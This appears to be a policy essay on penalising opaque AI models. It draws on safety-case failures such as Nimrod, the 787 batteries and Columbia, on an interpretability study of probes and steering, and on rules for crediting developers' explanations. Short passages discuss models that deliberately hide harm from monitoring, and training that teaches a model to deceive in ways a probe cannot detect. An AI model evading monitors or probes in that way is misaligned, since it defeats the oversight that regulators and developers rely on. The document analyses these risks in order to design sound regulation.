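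In the incentive model, q is almost zero if the reviewer doesn't read the reports. But cost was only part of the problem, because a superficial safety case can evidently be expensive too. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look hard for a fault. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

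Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech about the inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2013) complained of "paper safety" and of audits that checked only the process. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

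Safety work can also fail when people do read the reports. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people much more confident than they should be, given its ability to reveal real problems. They examined the safety work that preceded failures like Nimrod's in four other projects, including the Boeing 787's batteries, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Space Shuttle Columbia.

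The 787's battery maker scanned every battery for manufacturing defects such as wrinkles and debris. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show these defects. Under the odds rule for audits, a clean scan should not have changed anyone's estimate, because the detection rate for these defects was close to zero.

The maker also drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from one documented test that a failure in one cell would not spread to others. The company that designed the battery system used this conclusion in its risk calculation. Boeing reviewed that calculation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's work. The resulting claim was that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 billion flight hours, but both failures occurred in the first 52,000.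 If the claim had been true, the chance of a failure in that time would have been about 1 in 190,000. The system's designer, Boeing and the FAA all relied on the same test, so their acceptance of the maker's conclusion added little independent evidence.

On Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. Pressure rose when it should have stayed low, but the crew attributed this to an effect in the pipe, changed the test and accepted a reading from a different pipe as a pass. After a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia, a computer tool predicted dangerous damage, but the analysts thought the tool too pessimistic and judged the damage acceptable. In both cases the safety work produced a warning of the danger, and people explained it away because they already expected a good result.

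Rae and Alexander studied only projects that had ended in serious failures, and they knew what had gone wrong, so their cases can't show how often safety work is this uninformative. The cases still suggest that it would be useful to require AI developers to state, before an investigation, what result would make them raise the risk estimate. If no result would, the investigation should not lower the estimate either.

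### The case against making mechanism decisive

A regulator could avoid much of this by not asking for explanations. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators should authorise particular uses of a model based on external checks. They value evidence about a model's internals but think it should not be the deciding condition for release.

Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons. Nobody can explain how a surgeon's brain produces each decision. Hospitals and licensing bodies rely on training, examinations and supervised practice, and then monitor results. Patients can complain or sue, and a regulator can withdraw the surgeon's licence. A licence also covers only a particular kind of work. Konrad and colleagues think this restriction matters even more for AI, whose abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which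 AI helped consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on one beyond its abilities.

Under their proposal, each use needs six things:

- a defined scope;
- outputs that outsiders can check;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to challenge decisions;
- a procedure for withdrawing permission.

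The regulator refuses permission if any of these is missing, however strong the others are. For example, an excellent explanation of a model would not make up for a lack of monitoring.

Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a model does not give people control over it. Their main evidence is a gap of 53 percentage points reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. The model's answers identified 45.1% of the hazards, while a probe trained on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The 53 points are the difference between these two figures.

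Subtracting 45.1% from 98.2% doesn't make sense, because the 98.2% describes how well the probe ranks cases and the 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model's answers caught. Basu and colleagues also identified hazards in the answers by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the model's share to 72.9%. Subtracting that from 98.2% would leave a gap of about 25 points.

The probe may also have detected whether a case was real or invented. Doctors wrote half the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. The doctors' cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only told invented cases from real ones would have reached an AUROC of about 83%. The probe's 98.2% is well above that, but it may overstate how much the model's activations reveal about hazards.

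A more relevant result is that Basu and colleagues mostly failed to correct the model's errors by changing its activations. Their best method corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed none of the 144 classifications, although 3,695 features were associated with hazards. The autoencoder was trained on only 400 cases, so a better-trained one might have had more effect.

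These results are good evidence against lowering a risk estimate on the basis of a developer's claim that it could steer a model away from errors. They are much weaker evidence against using the model's internals to detect errors. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. A developer that used such a monitor could reasonably claim a lower risk once it had measured how many errors the monitor catches on new cases from real use.

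### When external checks are enough

The comparison with surgeons works when failures are visible, frequent and recoverable. Suppose 2% of patients usually die after a certain operation, but 6% of one surgeon's patients do. After 200 operations, the hospital would expect 4 deaths and see about 12, which chance alone would rarely produce. The deaths are irreversible, but the harm is limited to one surgeon's patients, and the hospital can prevent more by stopping the surgeon from operating.

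A catastrophe from an AI model may meet none of these conditions. If such catastrophes are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the model deliberately hides what it is doing, monitoring may miss the harm while it builds up. If the first failure kills thousands of people, withdrawing permission afterwards comes too late. A fault in a widely used model also exists in every copy, while surgeons' errors are mostly independent.

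Examiners also have long experience of how surgeons' knowledge and skill carry over from an examination to the operating theatre. They lack that experience with AI models, so a model's result on an equally hard test is much weaker evidence that it will perform as well in use.

Konrad and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that this internal evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. They also acknowledge that the external checks they recommend are often missing. In a review they cite, only 62 of 692 documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

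An opacity penalty can fit within their scheme if its size depends on how the model is used. When a model sorts X-rays and a radiologist checks every image, the hospital can count errors and correct most of them, so ignorance of the mechanism adds little uncertainty to the risk estimate. If the same model ran a chemical plant's safety controls without supervision, the operator might see no failures for years before a fatal one. The penalty should be much larger there, because external checks can't supply the missing evidence.

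### What should earn the credit

The easiest rule to administer gives developers credit for the methods they use. A developer might qualify by training a sparse autoencoder or spending six months on an investigation. A reviewer can check this from records, but the developer may have learned nothing about the harm in question. Superficial work would then satisfy the rule, so auditors would have nothing to expose and q would be zero. Records of methods are useful for checking a claim, but they should not reduce a risk estimate by themselves.

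A better rule gives credit for predictions that outsiders test. The developer submits its explanation and a procedure for using that explanation to predict the model's behaviour. Outsiders then choose new inputs and compare the predictions with those of a forecaster who has seen only the model's past answers. Without this comparison, the developer could earn credit for predicting behaviour that was already obvious from those answers.

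Suppose predictions based on the explanation agree with the forecaster's predictions from past answers on 950 of 1,000 inputs. If the explanation is right on 40 of the other 50 and the forecaster on 10, the explanation almost certainly contains real information, because guessing would do that well less than once in 80,000 attempts. But a thousand inputs are too few to reveal much about a behaviour that occurs once in a million uses. The outsiders should therefore concentrate on unusual inputs where only one of the two methods predicts harm.

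Credit could also depend on how many planted flaws the developer's audit finds. The reviewer can put the audit's detection and false alarm rates into the odds rule to work out whether the developer deserves credit and how much. This design rewards finding flaws rather than understanding the model, and finding flaws is often closer to what a risk estimate needs. But developers would tune their audits to whatever flaws the test contains, so outsiders would have to keep inventing new ones and keep them secret. They would also have to include sound models among the flawed ones.

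Partial credit would encourage developers to start work that is too expensive to finish. Take the developer for whom full understanding costs 150 and brings relief worth 100. If all the relief depends on full understanding, the developer does nothing. But if the first 20 of spending would justify relief worth 40, a developer who gets partial credit does that work and gains 20. The developer is also less tempted to spend 5 on a superficial version of the same work. With a fine of 100, auditors need to catch only about 11% of such attempts to make real work pay better.

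The rules for the German banks gave the most relief for small changes in the lowest estimates, which were also the hardest to check. Partial credit for AI developers could have the same problem. A regulator should not give a developer extra credit for lowering its claimed risk from one in a million to one in 10 million unless a test can distinguish the two.

Credit for an explanation should expire when the model changes, because an explanation of one version may be wrong about the next. But few developers would bother if they had to start again each time. Suppose an explanation costs 60, relief is worth 100 a year, and the developer replaces its model every three months. Each version would then earn relief worth only 25. Outsiders could instead repeat the tests on each new version for 5 and restore the credit if the explanation still passed. If it passed every time, explaining the first version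 and retesting the next three would cost 75, less than the 100 of relief for the year.

Developers should also not choose their own reviewers. Suppose one review firm exposes 20% of superficial explanations and another exposes 60%. With a fine of 100, a developer who can hire the first firm gains 55 from a superficial explanation and 40 from real work. If the regulator assigns one of the two firms at random, the average detection rate is 40%, and the gain from a superficial explanation falls to 15.

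The Nimrod's independent adviser didn't read the reports, so independence alone would not have saved the aircraft. After the inquiry, Britain went further and created the Military Aviation Authority, which Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, describes as an independent regulator. For AI, the regulator could measure q by planting false explanations, and stop using reviewers who miss too many.

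The banks' record supports both outside testing and repeated testing. Banks had to validate their approved models every year and adjust any whose estimates didn't match actual defaults, yet the gap persisted in all five years. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors checked models one at a time, which made it harder to tell whether a model's errors came from bias or chance. A regulator that collected results from many AI developers could look for patterns that no single review would reveal, such as a test method that nearly every model passes.

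### Side effects

A penalty might lead developers to build models that are easier to explain but less capable. This can be a good trade, such as when a simpler model does the job and reviewers can show that it is safe. But a weaker model can be more dangerous in use. Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B, a language model designed to pass information through 33,732 named medical concepts. It identified 35% of the hazards in the test, compared with 45% for Qwen, an ordinary model of similar size. The two models differ in other ways, so the named concepts may not be the reason for the gap.

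The same model shows that internals can look clear without explaining much. Nearly all of its concepts were inactive at any moment, and Basu and colleagues concluded that they contributed very little to its computation. Changing the concepts related to hazards worked no better than changing random ones. A reviewer who gave the model credit for its readable concepts would have rewarded something that had little to do with its answers.

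Developers could also produce this appearance through training. If they reward a model whenever a probe finds no sign of deception, the model may learn not to deceive, or to deceive in a way that the probe can't detect. The probe gives the same reading in both cases. METR had a similar worry about training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. To keep the evidence reliable, developers could exclude from training any method that earns credit, and regulators could reserve some methods that developers have never seen. Neither precaution is perfect, because a model that learns to hide from one probe may also become harder to read with other probes.

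Finally, an opacity penalty could favour large companies. In Germany, only the largest banks could justify the cost of an approved risk system. After the reform, they increased their lending by about 9% compared with the other banks. If relief from an opacity penalty costs 60, an AI company with many customers might gain 100 from it, while a competitor with the same model and a fifth of the customers would gain only 20. The smaller company would therefore bear the penalty even though its model is no more opaque.

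Public funding for shared audit tools would reduce this advantage, and so would letting a small company that builds on another developer's model reuse that developer's evidence. But if the small company retrains the model or gives it new tools, someone must check whether the evidence still applies. A regulator could instead exempt small companies from the penalty, but their models can still cause large disasters, and the exemption would leave the public with risk estimates that are too low.
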